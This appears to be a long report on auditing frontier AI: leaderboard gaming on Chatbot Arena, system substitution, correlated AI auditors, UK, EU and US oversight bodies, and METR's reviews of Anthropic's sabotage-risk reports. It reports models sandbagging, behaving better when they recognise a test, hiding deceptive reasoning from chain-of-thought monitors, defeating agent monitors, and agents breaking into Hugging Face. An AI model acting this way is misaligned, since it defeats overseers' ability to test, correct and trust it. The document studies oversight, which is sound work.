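Auditors in an auditing game know how many models there are, but a real developer may build many versions and decide which results outsiders see. The best-documented example of this comes from Chatbot Arena, a website that ranks language models. A visitor types a question, receives answers from two unnamed models and votes for the better one. A statistical method similar to chess ratings turns the votes into scores. The Arena measures which answers people prefer and isn't a safety audit, but the press and the industry treat its rankings as an independent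 check on developers' claims.

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) reported that companies could enter several unnamed versions of a model on the Arena, see the scores privately and publish only the score they chose. For January to March 2025, the paper identified 27 private versions from Meta, which was about to release Llama 4, and ten from Google. Meta had another 16 on the Arena's leaderboard for models that handle images. Many of the paper's authors work for Cohere, whose models compete on the Arena.

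Private testing can inflate a score even if all the versions are equally good. Each measured score is the version's true quality plus a random error, because it depends on which visitors happened to vote and what they asked. The version with the highest score has usually been lucky. The table shows how much luck adds to the highest score on average, if the errors follow a bell curve. The standard error is the typical size of the random error, and it shrinks as votes accumulate.

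| Equally good versions tested | Average error in the best score, in standard errors | In points, if the standard error is 11 | In points, if it is 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.6 | 6 | 3 |
| 10 | 1.5 | 17 | 8 |
| 27 | 2.0 | 22 | 10 |
| 50 | 2.2 | 25 | 11 |

To test this on the real site, the Cohere researchers entered the same model twice under different names. The copies scored 1052 and 1069, and four other models ranked between them. The margins of error were about 20 points either way. If these are the usual 95% margins, the standard error was roughly 11 points.

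LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* points out that the two margins overlap, so the gap between the copies is ordinary noise. This is true, but it doesn't answer the criticism, because a company that can publish the higher-scoring of two identical copies benefits from that noise.

The operators had a better argument about the size of the effect. They calculated a gain of about 11 points after 50 private tests and 3,000 votes, which matches the table if the standard error is 5. They also objected that a simulation in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, which showed much larger gains, used an arbitrary spread between versions. The paper is also inconsistent about the simulation, giving the gain as about 100 points from 10 versions in one place and about 50 points from 20 versions in another. The simulation is therefore poor evidence of how much companies gained.

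The error from luck also shrinks as new visitors vote on the published version. If a score based on 3,000 votes is 11 points too high, another 3,000 votes would reduce the error to about 5 or 6 points on average. Discarding the earlier votes would remove this error at once.

When a developer picks the version of a model that does best on the test, new votes can't correct for that choice. The Cohere researchers also entered two different versions of a larger model, which scored 1097 and 1059, a somewhat bigger gap than luck usually produces. LMArena thinks it is good that the site helps companies find their best model, and choosing the better version is normal product development. But the version that Arena visitors prefer may be no better at other tasks, and more votes from the same kind of visitor won't show whether it is.

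The two sides also disagreed about fairness. *The Leaderboard Illusion* found no private versions from academic laboratories and concluded that only some companies knew about the option. LMArena replied that its policy on unreleased models had been public since March 2024 and that it treated everyone alike. But it promised to state explicitly in a future policy that all providers could test several versions, which suggests that the old policy had not made this clear.

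The Arena's first reply was that it publishes a score only for the model a company releases. The software developer Simon Willison thought this missed the most interesting point, which is that the public loses information about how well companies are doing if they can quietly withdraw their other versions. As in New York, outsiders can't tell whether a silent company has anything to hide.

*The Leaderboard Illusion* recommended that LMArena publish every score permanently and limit how many versions a company can test at once, for example to three. LMArena's September 2025 policy still lets companies test several versions and see the results privately, but it marks a released model's score as preliminary until enough new votes arrive. The new votes remove most of the effect of luck from that score, but the results for the other versions remain secret.

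The same arithmetic applies to safety tests. Suppose a model gives dangerous answers to 10% of a certain kind of question, and it passes a test if at most 14 of its 200 answers, or 7%, are dangerous. It has about a 9% chance of passing by luck. If a company tests 27 equally dangerous versions, each on a fresh sample of questions, the chance that at least one passes is about 93%. The company can then show an auditor a genuine test record for the version that passed. To interpret the record, the auditor needs to know how many other versions the company tested, which she can learn only from the company's staff or internal records.

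### When the tested system isn't the one in use

A developer could also give auditors a system that differs from the one its customers use. This appears to have happened on Chatbot Arena in April 2025, when Meta's Llama 4 Maverick rose to second place, puzzling users who thought it was worse than lower-ranked models. The news article *Researchers Say the Most Popular Tool for Grading AIs Unfairly Favors Meta* repeats a possible explanation from TechCrunch, that Meta had entered a slightly different version "optimized for conversationality". *The Leaderboard Illusion* notes that nothing guaranteed that the ranked version matched the public one.

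Nobody seems to have measured how often developers do this in audits, and most of the research is theoretical. In *Incentive Aware AI Regulations*, Singh and colleagues showed that a provider could pass a fairness rule by switching at random between two models that each fail it. Banning such mixtures would also exclude some providers that comply, because a regulator that sees only results could not distinguish the mixture from one honest model that scores 75% for both groups of users. To tell the two apart, the regulator would have to look inside the service.

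An auditor can sometimes detect a substitution by putting the same questions to the version she was given and to the public product. Suppose the first gives dangerous answers to 2% of the questions and the second to 6%. With 100 questions each, she would expect two and six dangerous answers, a difference that chance could easily produce. With 1,000 each, she would expect 20 and 60, which chance almost certainly would not produce. She should test the public product through ordinary customer accounts so that the developer can't recognise her. Black-box access is well suited to this comparison because it shows how the product really behaves. But she can't make the comparison for a version without safeguards or an internal research model, because neither is available to the public.

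Brundage and colleagues propose that, from AAL-2 upwards, auditors confirm that they examined the model in use. But even good evidence that a test took place may not show which system was tested. *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (Ghanem and Al-Bander, 2026) grades audit evidence by who could have falsified it. A system's own account of what it did is the weakest kind, and logs that the provider controls are a little better. Records registered by an outside witness are stronger because later changes would show, and records from secure hardware are stronger still because they make it hard to invent the data at all. The paper warns that an authentic record can still cover only part of what matters. An untampered log of a test, for example, provides no evidence about a version the auditor never saw.

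### AI auditors with the same blind spots

Auditors have good reason to use AI assistants, because human experts are scarce and an assistant can read thousands of answers that no human team would have time for. In the UK game, however, the auditors' AI assistants made some of the false alarms worse. One noted that Baobab had scored 49.9% on a science test and wrongly suggested that a result so close to half might be deliberate.

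AI assistants may also miss the same things as the system they examine. Suppose an AI system fails to notice 10% of its own faults, and an AI auditor also misses 10%. If their errors are independent, both miss a fault in 0.1 × 0.1 = 1% of cases. But if both run on similar models, a fault that fools one is more likely to fool the other. Statisticians measure this with a correlation, which is 0 when the errors are unrelated and 1 when the two always fail together. Ghanem and Al-Bander use the standard formula, in which *a* and *b* are the two miss rates and *r* is the correlation:

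P(both miss) = *ab* + *r* × √(*a*(1 − *a*) × *b*(1 − *b*))

With both miss rates at 10%, the square root is 0.09. At a correlation of 0.5, both miss the same 5.5% of faults (0.01 + 0.5 × 0.09), more than five times the 1% expected if their errors were independent. At a correlation of 1, both miss the same 10%, so the auditor catches no additional faults.

Adding more auditors of the same kind helps little. Ghanem and Al-Bander assume the correlation comes from faults that everything built on the same model misses for the same reason. In the example, these make up about 5.3% of all faults, so even a hundred auditors from the same model family would leave at least that share undetected. A single auditor with independent errors would leave 1%.

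AI systems from different companies may also make similar mistakes. Ghanem and Al-Bander cite a study in which nine AI judges from seven model families together carried about as much information as two independent votes. By their formula, this implies an average correlation of about 0.44 between judges. Software engineers found the same problem decades earlier. In an experiment by Knight and Leveson, 27 programs written independently to the same specification failed together far more often than chance would predict. Later theorists attributed such failures to inputs that are hard for everyone. A human expert may also struggle with these hard cases, even though she doesn't share an AI system's training.

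Nobody knows the correlation for a real pair of frontier model and AI auditor, so the 5.5% is only an illustration. *AuditBench* doesn't provide it, because its investigator was a Claude model and the models in its main experiment were versions of Meta's Llama. An overseer could estimate the correlation by giving several AI auditors the same planted flaws and counting how often they miss the same ones. Until someone does, an auditor of one company's model would be prudent not to rely mainly on that company's AI.

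### Do real flaws resemble planted ones?

All of these detection rates are for flaws that researchers designed. Real flaws may be easier or harder to find.

Researchers usually plant a flaw through brief, narrow training, which tends to leave compact traces inside the model. Sheshadri and colleagues acknowledge that this may make their models easier to audit than ones in which a bad tendency developed gradually and spread more widely. Taylor and colleagues found that further training on one example restored their sandbagging models' abilities, but they similarly caution that a model sandbagging to protect its own goal might resist such training, or perform well only when it recognised that it was in training.

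But real sandbagging could also be easier to catch. The red team trained its models directly to underperform, so the models didn't need to work out when or how to do it. A real model might have to reason about this in writing, where an auditor could read it. A model that understood it was deceiving people might also show clearer signs of deception in its activations than Cedar, which may have just learned a habit. The red team's method is closest to what a dishonest developer would do, and may be a poor guide to flaws that arise by accident.

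The tests in the UK game also had clear right answers, so the auditors could measure a model's score before and after training. Auditors would find it much harder to catch a model that did slightly worse safety research than it could, because there may be no correct answer to train it on.

Researchers could compare planted flaws with real ones by keeping past audit reports and checking them against flaws discovered after release. This would show which real flaws auditors missed, but only those that somebody eventually found.

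## Government bodies: the UK AI Security Institute and the EU AI Office

The UK's AI Security Institute, which organised the sandbagging game, has no legal power over the developers whose models it tests. The European Commission's AI Office gained such powers in August 2026 but has fewer specialists. Neither body depends on fees from the companies it checks, so neither would lose a client by reporting problems. But the institute could lose access to the next model, and the AI Office has to know which documents and tests to demand.

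### How the British institute acquired its skill

The AI Security Institute is a research organisation inside a government department, and says it was designed "like a startup in the government". It receives £66 million a year and has priority use of public computing facilities worth more than £1.5 billion. In October 2026 the government promised it another £120 million, according to The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*. That is nearly two years of its earlier funding.

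Much of the UK AI Security Institute's expertise came from the companies it tests. Its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, previously led OpenAI's governance team. Its chief scientist, Geoffrey Irving, and its research director, Chris Summerfield, have between them led teams at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford. The interim director, Adam Beaumont, was chief AI officer at GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency.

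The institute can't match what developers pay. In 2025 it advertised technical jobs at about £65,000 to £145,000 (the top salary was worth about $190,000), while Anthropic was advertising research-engineering jobs in San Francisco at more than $300,000, excluding any shares. The institute offers influence instead. In its August 2026 job advertisement, *Technical Programme Manager, Cyber & Autonomous Systems*, it promises "direct lines to No. 10", the Prime Minister's office, and calls itself the world's largest and best-funded team working on advanced AI risks. People who accept lower pay for this probably worry about AI more than the average employee of a developer. According to Che and Kartik's theory, this greater worry gives them a reason to search hard.

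The institute has used this expertise to build its own tests. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), a New York Times report, describes four of the institute's experts tricking a chatbot into giving instructions for making anthrax. When the chatbot refused a direct request, they used a custom algorithm.

The UK AI Security Institute evaluated Claude Mythos Preview, a model that Anthropic withheld from general release because of its hacking ability. In April 2026 the institute reported that Mythos solved 73% of its expert-level hacking puzzles, which no model could do a year earlier. The institute had also built a simulated company network and designed a 32-step attack on it, from first reconnaissance to full control, that it estimated would take a human about 20 hours. Mythos completed the attack in three of ten attempts and averaged 22 steps, compared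 with 16 for Claude Opus 4.6, the next best model.

The simulated attack partly answers the objection that hacking exercises measure only skill at puzzles. But the network had no defenders, and the model faced no penalty for setting off alarms, so the institute did not conclude that Mythos could break into a well-protected company. The number of attempts was also small, and three successes in ten are compatible with a true success rate from about 7% to 65%.

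Designing such a network takes far more expertise than the arithmetic in a New York bias audit, and no single client would have had much reason to pay for it. The institute can reuse the network to test every developer's next model, which spreads the cost. It will need harder networks once models complete this attack every time.

### Access by consent

Under voluntary agreements, developers give the institute models before release. The institute says its close work with companies also gives it "privileged access" to their development approaches. This access probably provides information that no test would, but the institute has to stay on good terms with the companies to keep that access.

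When the institute set out its approach in 2024, it said it would publish only selected results, leave out proprietary and sensitive information, and keep its detailed methods confidential so that nobody could prepare for the tests. These precautions are sensible, since a list of working attacks would help criminals. But an outsider who sees no result for a model can't tell whether the institute found a danger or never tested the model.

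The institute cannot compel a developer to give it access. Without access, it can still test the public product as any customer can, but only after release and with the safeguards in place. In April 2024, during the institute's first year, Politico reported that most of the leading developers had not yet given it the early access it expected. *Public vs Private Bodies* (Stein, Gandhi and colleagues, 2024) cites Politico's reporting among its evidence that a lack of access, staff and competence has limited the auditing of AI.

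Access has improved since then, and developers have their own reasons to cooperate. They get free tests from skilled people, and they can tell customers that a government has examined the model. They may also hope to avoid a law requiring them to cooperate. In October 2026 the British government said it was examining "stronger legal protections" against AI risks, according to WAM's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026). In the same announcement, it said the institute was evaluating the latest models "following work with leading AI developers and the US Government". This suggests that the institute had to negotiate for access and that the US government had some say in it.

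The British government also wants other things from developers. techUK, the technology industry's trade association, reports in its summary *Budget Bytes* that OpenAI and Anthropic will provide up to £200 million in model credits and access for a new national biosecurity programme. This is more than the £165 million of public money in the programme and about three times the institute's annual budget before the increase. The credits give ministers one more reason to avoid a quarrel with the two companies, though they aren't a payment for testing and there is no evidence that they have softened any report. In *The UK's AI Security Institute*, the journalist Ros Taylor (2026) sees the institute as treading "a delicate path" as calls for regulation grow.

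### What the AI Office can demand

The EU's AI Act imposes duties on any company that provides a general-purpose AI model in the EU. Providers of models that pose a systemic risk, meaning a risk of large-scale harm, must also evaluate those models, try to make them misbehave, reduce the risks they find, protect the models from attack and report serious incidents. These duties began in August 2025, but the European Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026.

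The AI Office usually starts with informal technical discussions, which the European Commission calls its "first tool of choice". If these are not enough, the Office can formally request information, demand access to a model to evaluate it, or order the provider to reduce a risk. It can also tell a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) gives the maximum fine as €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of €20 billion could owe €600 million.

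On paper, the AI Office has a stronger position than the British institute. The EU AI Act lets the Commission demand access to a model through a programming interface or other technical means, including source code, and appoint independent experts to evaluate the model on its behalf. A developer that dislikes the result can't end the relationship unless it stops offering its models in the EU.

But the British institute had published its tests of Mythos months before the AI Office could demand access to any model. Before August, European officials also needed developers' consent. Pisonero Hernández, in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*, reports that Anthropic had offered the EU's cybersecurity agency access to Mythos. So skilled people got access to the model through consent before EU law could require it, but only because Anthropic was willing.

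The EU also relies on developers to hire outside evaluators. ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) reports that Henna Virkkunen, the Commission vice-president responsible for technology, said in November 2026 that the Act requires outside experts to test very capable models. The Act itself requires testing, but the detailed provisions on outside evaluators are in the Code of Practice. The Code asks companies to have qualified independent evaluators test a model for systemic risks, in addition to the company's own tests, and to give those evaluators enough access, information and time.

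The Code excuses a company from using an outside evaluator for a risk in two cases. The first is when its model is at least as safe, with respect to that risk, as a comparable model that has already passed. The second is when the company searches early, for example with a public call open for 20 business days, and still can't appoint anyone qualified. The second exception is reasonable for a field with only a few hundred specialists, but it means that a company can go without an outside audit when auditors are scarce, and that the AI Office needs enough expertise of its own to judge whether the company rejected good candidates.

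A company that doesn't sign the Code has to comply with the Act in some other way. *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI among the signatories. Elon Musk's company signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta did not sign.

### Who does the AI Office's technical work

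A Commission official told Soares in July 2026 that the AI Office had 145 staff in six teams, including 38 in AI safety and 34 in regulation and compliance. In a reply to a member of the European Parliament, Virkkunen said the safety unit had over 40 people, most with technical backgrounds, particularly in cybersecurity. The Commission has proposed 38 more posts for enforcement, subject to the 2027 budget.

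The Office can also call on outside experts. Its lead scientific adviser, Alessandro Abate, is a professor who works on the verification and control of AI systems. A scientific panel of 60 experts also advises it, according to Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026). The panel includes the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, who also advises the British institute. Under the Act, panel members must be independent of AI providers, and the panel can formally alert the Commission to a dangerous model. These advisers give the Office much more knowledge than its staff alone could provide, but part-time advisers can't spend weeks testing every new model.

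The Office can hire contractors for that work. In 2025 it invited bids worth about €9 million for help with risks such as biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control over AI systems. This would buy perhaps ten moderate-assurance (AAL-2) audits at the prices Brundage and colleagues estimated, and the contractors also have to develop the tests. Contractors bring skills quickly, but the Office will learn less if they gain most of the practical experience. Some of the best-qualified organisations may also test models for developers and hope to do so again.

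### The first requests for information

The AI Office used its new powers within a month. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates the first requests for information to 24 August 2026, while Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives 29 August. The earlier date is more likely, because Borak's *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (2026) reported the requests on 26 August.

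According to Mondaq, the Commission sent two sets of requests. One went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data and had not joined the informal discussions, and asked about those summaries and copyright. The other went to developers of some of the most advanced models and asked about security, independent evaluations and monitoring after release. Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (2026) reports that, according to Virkkunen, the safety requests did not go to every provider because the Commission had already been in close contact with some of them. This rewards companies that talk to the regulator early, but the Office may hold less evidence that is formal and legally accountable about the companies it knows best.

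The Commission can fine a provider that answers a formal request with incorrect, incomplete or misleading information, so lying carries a risk that it doesn't carry in Crawford and Sobel's model of cheap talk. But a fine deters lying only if the Office has some chance of discovering the lie. Suppose a company would gain €50 million by hiding a problem and would be fined €600 million if caught. It would expect to lose money only if the chance of discovery were above about 8%. At 2%, the expected fine would be just €12 million. The Office's technical staff therefore strengthen its legal powers even if they never test a model, because they make a false answer more likely to be discovered.

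In October the Commission named OpenAI and Anthropic as recipients. Both companies had admitted that their models broke into other organisations' systems during tests that summer. OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, a platform where programmers share AI models. According to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which summarises a Euronews report, the Office had found the companies' voluntarily disclosed documents insufficient. It therefore had reason to use its power to demand more.

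Lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers these incidents, because some think it applies only to models already on the market. Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* quotes a Commission official as saying that the rules do not apply during testing, but do apply if a model leaves the test environment and affects the EU market, as happened at Hugging Face. If courts accept this view, the Office could act after a model had escaped, but it would be less clear whether it could inspect the test environment beforehand, when it might prevent the escape. Virkkunen has said that the rules cover a model's whole life cycle, so the Commission may claim wider powers than this official did.

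On 6 November the Office sent OpenAI and Anthropic more questions. It asked how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and how the companies had changed their risk assessments and security. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, adds that the Commission asked about reports that new models were becoming technically harder to monitor.

Virkkunen told journalists that the Office needed to ask because, although companies had reported incidents as the Act requires, the Commission lacked an overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press. She added that the companies sometimes did not know what their agents were doing. The reporting duty can therefore miss incidents even when a developer is honest, because a developer can only report what it has noticed. To find the rest, an overseer would have to examine the logs itself or check how the developer monitors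 its agents.

Three civil-society organisations made a similar argument in an open letter, which Uuk describes, with support from two members of the European Parliament and researchers including Stuart Russell. They pointed out that the Act's most demanding duties depend on what providers declare about themselves, and asked the EU to build the capacity to verify those declarations, including those about computing power and evaluation results. By late November the Commission was still gathering information.

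### The American institute

A third arrangement is the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Department of Commerce. Like the British institute, it tests models under voluntary agreements. OpenAI and Anthropic signed the first of these in 2024, when it was called the US AI Safety Institute. Most leading developers are based in the US, so it is awkward for them to refuse a body that belongs to their own government and has close links to its national security agencies. But when the department renamed the institute in June 2025, it also told CAISI to guard against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology by foreign governments. CAISI therefore both examines American developers and defends them against regulators such as the AI Office. Its interest in national security gives it a strong reason to look for some dangers, such as help with cyberattacks.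 Its role in defending developers doesn't make its tests inaccurate, but it gives CAISI less reason to publicise a finding that would strengthen the case for foreign regulation.

### How many people a public body needs

Governments had to decide how many specialists to hire before anyone knew how much work there would be. Stein and colleagues looked for guidance in nine other auditing regimes. Eight were American and covered company accounts, credit ratings of securities, aircraft safety, medical software, radio devices, and cybersecurity at nuclear plants, defence contractors and power grids. The ninth was the EU's regime for large online platforms.

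For each regime, they asked who develops the audit, who collects the evidence and who judges it. They found that public bodies do more of this work when four conditions hold:

- Accidents could badly hurt outsiders.
- The risks are poorly understood.
- Checking a company's claims is expensive.
- The audit requires sensitive information.

Public bodies also do more of the auditing where a few companies dominate the market, since fewer audits are needed. They are heavily involved at every stage in aviation. Private laboratories, by contrast, check most radio devices, because there are too many for a government to test, the potential harm is relatively low and the tests are easier.

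Frontier AI has few developers, uncertain risks and sensitive information, so in most respects it resembles aviation more than radio devices. Stein and colleagues therefore recommend that public bodies take part directly in tests that need grey-box or white-box access or concern critical risks. Private auditors under public supervision could handle company governance, most security audits and simple black-box tests. Brundage and colleagues want private auditors to do most of the auditing. Both groups favour a mixture of public and private auditing, and they disagree mainly about who should do the most sensitive tests.

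The study's main weakness is that it doesn't show whether the audits work, only who conducts them in each industry. Aviation is among its clearest examples of a strong public role, yet the US aviation regulator let Boeing certify almost all of the 737 MAX. The researchers also measured the conditions with rough proxies, such as the length of technical standards and the number of news articles about a risk. Nine cases can't establish that the conditions caused the differences.

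They also found that regulators in several industries, including aviation and medical devices, learned through continued access to companies' information. This allowed the regulators to write more standardised guidelines and eventually leave more of the auditing to private firms. If AI regulation develops the same way, a government that leaves all the difficult tests to private evaluators may never learn enough to supervise them.

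To estimate staffing, Stein and colleagues divided the number of public employees involved in each kind of audit by the industry's revenue, then multiplied the result by $25 billion, their figure for the US generative AI industry's 2024 revenue.

| What public staff oversee | Staff in that industry | Equivalent for a $25 billion AI industry |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear plants' cybersecurity | About 40 | 1,250–2,000 |
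| Aircraft safety | About 1,800 | 600–900 |
| Power grids' cybersecurity | Under 30 | 250–400 |
| Medical devices | About 1,200 | 100–200 |
| Credit ratings of securities | 30 | Under 30 |
| Company accounts | Under 30 | Under 30 |

The researchers conclude that a public body in a jurisdiction such as the United States or the EU may need hundreds of auditing staff if AI's risks remain high. The table shows how uncertain this number is. The highest estimate multiplies a few dozen people by more than 40, because the researchers put the revenue of the nuclear cybersecurity market at only about half a billion dollars. The lowest is also misleading, because it counts two officials at the US securities regulator who deal with the PCAOB, the audit board created after Enron, but not the board's own staff of several hundred.

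Revenue is also a poor guide to how much auditing is needed, as Stein and colleagues acknowledge. A company whose sales double doesn't necessarily release twice as many models, and a new model with few customers may be the most dangerous.

Their second method, which counts the work for each model, is more useful. They guess that within one to three years, a thorough test by experts trying to draw out one class of dangerous behaviour could take 10–100 person-months. They give the same range for tests with white-box access, studies of how people use the model, and studies of its wider effects on society. Together, the four would take 40–400 person-months per model, so an overseer that examined ten models a year would need 33–333 people for this work alone.

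The British institute has more than 100 technical staff, which is within this range, but many of them do research instead of auditing. The AI Office is in a weaker position. A single test at the low end of the estimate would occupy over a quarter of its 38-person safety team for a month, and one at the high end would need more people than the whole team. Its safety and compliance teams together have 72 people, and would have 110 if the EU approved all the new posts and assigned them to those teams. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a recommendation of at least 160 staff for general-purpose AI by 2030, from a report by Pour Demain, a non-profit that also helped to write the open letter.

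The Office could manage with fewer people by being selective about what it examines. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, a French non-profit, told Soares that the Office should concentrate on the few companies with the most capable models. It could also repeat a sample of developers' tests, as the back-checkers did in Gujarat, and leave most of the testing to others.

### Staff who move between overseer and developer

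Both bodies must recruit from a small pool of specialists, many of whom have worked for a developer or could. Stein and colleagues used salaries to measure how rare the skills are for each kind of audit. A deep-learning engineer earned about $150,000–$182,000 in 2024, more than people with the relevant skills in any of the nine other audit regimes. The leading developers pay much more, so an overseer must expect to lose some of its best people to them.

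Recruits from developers bring recent knowledge, which matters because methods in the field change every few months. The British institute built its technical leadership from such recruits, and it probably could not have tested Mythos so soon with career civil servants alone. Staff who leave for a developer may also do some good there, since they know what evidence an overseer needs.

But movement in either direction can give an auditor a stake in a developer's success. Koivula and Tlaie point out that assessors who used to work for an AI company usually can't sell their shares in it until some time has passed. If an assessor holds shares worth $2 million, a report that lowers the company's value by 1% costs her $20,000. Koivula and Tlaie also warn that assessors may later take jobs at companies they have evaluated. Elizabeth Kelly, the first director of the US AI Safety Institute, later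 joined Anthropic. Rishi Sunak, who founded the British institute as prime minister, became an adviser to Anthropic and Microsoft in 2025. Neither move shows that an earlier decision was biased, but other officials can see from them that such jobs exist.

Research on other regulators has found both good and bad effects. In *The Revolving Door and the SEC's Enforcement Outcomes* (2015), Ed deHaan and colleagues followed the careers of 336 lawyers at the US securities regulator. On average, the prospect of a private job was associated with tougher enforcement, presumably because the lawyers wanted to show their skill, although there were signs of leniency in some cases. In *From Revolving Doors to Regulatory Capture?* (2018), Haris Tabakovic and Thomas Wollmann found that US patent examiners granted more patents to firms that later hired them, and that those patents seemed to be of lower quality.

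The difference may depend on what the future employer values. A law firm that defends companies wants someone who knows how to win a hard case, while a firm that applies for patents benefits directly from a generous examiner. AI developers have some of both motives. They hire people to attack their own models, so an evaluator who finds a serious flaw demonstrates a skill they want. But they may be less keen to hire someone who publicly told them not to release a product. If so, the hope of a job at a developer would encourage government evaluators to become good at finding flaws and to report them privately, but would discourage them from pressing for a delay. Nobody seems to have tested this with AI evaluators.

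Governments could require a waiting period before an evaluator joins a company she has tested, as financial regulators do for auditors. This would reduce the temptation to go easy on a future employer but make recruitment harder. If a developer would pay her $150,000 a year more than the government, a one-year ban costs her $150,000. A public body that already pays less than its competitors would have to persuade her to accept that further loss.

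## Outside evaluators inside Anthropic, 2025–2026

Unlike the AI Office, which can order Anthropic to hand over documents, METR can't order the company to do anything. Even so, in October 2026 Anthropic gave six METR staff members laptops, office space and access to internal systems. METR's access had grown over fourteen months, so its published work gives some idea of what an outsider can find with each kind of access.

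METR began as a project of the Alignment Research Center, a Californian non-profit, and became independent in December 2023. Its early dealings with developers were informal. According to *Clarifying METR's auditing role*, Anthropic, OpenAI and others tried out evaluation procedures with it and gave it some non-public access and free computing credits. METR thought evaluators needed formal commitments instead.

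### A question that changed a report

In the summer of 2025, Anthropic wrote a report on the risk of sabotage by its models Claude Opus 4 and Claude Opus 4.1. Sabotage here means harmful actions that a model takes on its own and that help bring about a later catastrophe. Anthropic argued that the risk was very low but not negligible, and asked METR to check the argument. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) lists what Anthropic shared: the unredacted report, a draft critique by one of Anthropic's own teams, sample data from tests of the models' behaviour, and the evidence behind an earlier decision that Opus 4 hadn't crossed a threshold for autonomy.

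METR also asked Anthropic to confirm a list of assumptions, including that nobody had trained the model to hide a relevant ability. Another was that training had not penalised the model for writing about deception in its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it answers. A model penalised for this may learn to leave such reasoning out and misbehave anyway, and anyone monitoring its chain of thought would see nothing wrong.

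Anthropic first indicated that training pressure on the chain of thought was negligible. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated further, found evidence that the pressure may not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report. To prompt this correction, METR needed to know how training can spoil a safety test and needed a company willing to investigate, but it didn't need the model's weights. Anthropic seems not to have known the right answer when METR first asked, so an honest but less expert reviewer would probably have accepted the wrong one.

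METR wanted to compare Anthropic's answers with what its employees believed. Anthropic asked for volunteers and let METR contact them and other staff privately, but METR had interviewed only one person by the time it finished. That person's account was broadly consistent with the company's, but one interview can establish little. More interviews would be a good way to check what is widely known in the company, but they could still miss what a few people are keeping quiet. If a quarter of the relevant staff knew that an answer was wrong, one randomly chosen interviewee would be among them 25% of the time, and 15 interviews would reach at least one of them about 99% of the time. If only one employee in 50 knew, 15 interviews would reach one only about 26% of the time.

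METR agreed that the risk was low. It mainly disagreed with the claim that Opus 4 could not hide bad intentions without reasoning about them in writing. METR thought the model might hide them by something like instinct, and might recognise a test without writing anything down. It considered both unlikely to matter much in a model of such limited ability.

Anthropic also asked METR to judge its redactions. METR found them small and justified, mostly because the details would have helped competitors, but recommended that the company summarise what it had withheld about the differences between models. In the public version, Anthropic then disclosed that METR had seen an estimate of how much more computation went into Opus 4, but didn't give the estimate. Anthropic reviewed METR's text before publication, under a non-disclosure agreement, and changed nothing.

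In March 2026 METR reviewed a similar report on Claude Opus 4.6, again reading an unredacted copy and commenting on the redactions. It agreed that the risk was "very low but not negligible" but doubted that Anthropic's tests for bad behaviour were sensitive enough. The model might behave better when it recognised a test, and METR noted some minor misbehaviour that the tests had missed. It also said it would have been less confident if the public hadn't already used the model for weeks without a major incident. That evidence was available to anyone, but only after the release, and an assessment is most useful before then.

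The same month, one METR employee spent three weeks inside Anthropic trying to defeat some of the systems that monitor its AI agents. METR reports that the employee found several new vulnerabilities, which a document review would probably have missed.

### Criticising a case and building one

In May 2026 METR accepted Anthropic's conclusion that the risk from Opus 4.6 in automated research was very low, but rejected the argument for it. The concern is that a model could take over the work of developing AI or another technology and speed it up dangerously. Anthropic's February risk report had based its conclusion partly on a survey of employees who used the model. METR thought the survey provided little evidence because the sample was small, the questions were too coarse and badly framed, and METR's own earlier research had found that people answer such questions inaccurately. Anthropic had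 also counted a missing reply as a "no". Its argument also overlooked the possibility that AI could speed up research a great deal before it automated all of it.

METR therefore judged that the section did not adequately support its conclusion. If METR had seen only the section's evidence, it would probably have disagreed about the risk as well. It agreed because of other evidence, including its own tests of the model and the absence of public reports that Opus 4.6 had automated any important field.

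This review also used non-public material, but there were no marked redactions for METR to assess. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* explains that Anthropic's case relied substantially on evidence outside the published report, such as internal test suites and signs of acceleration that the company monitored. METR did not examine whether Anthropic was right to leave this evidence out, and readers cannot see such omissions the way they can see redactions.

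A reviewer who criticises a developer's case starts from claims, methods and evidence that the developer chose. She can find a weak step or a missing possibility, as METR did, but a bad argument for safety doesn't mean the system is dangerous. To judge the danger, she has to build her own case. She chooses the question, decides what would count as an answer, gathers the data and tests whether other reasonable methods give a different result. This takes more staff, and much more access, because she can't know in advance which records she will need.

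Auditing also takes methods that people in the field trust. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Ajeya Cotra (2026), who works for METR but was writing in her own name, argues that talk of "verifying" and "auditing" is premature. She points out that companies rarely make standardised claims about safety that anyone could cleanly confirm or refute, and that nobody has a settled way to measure whether a capable AI system would try to escape human control. She thinks standards can't develop if everyone relies on experts' private judgement, so the evidence should be public. That makes redactions a bigger problem than in financial auditing, where a reader who can't see the evidence at least knows the rules the auditor applied to it.

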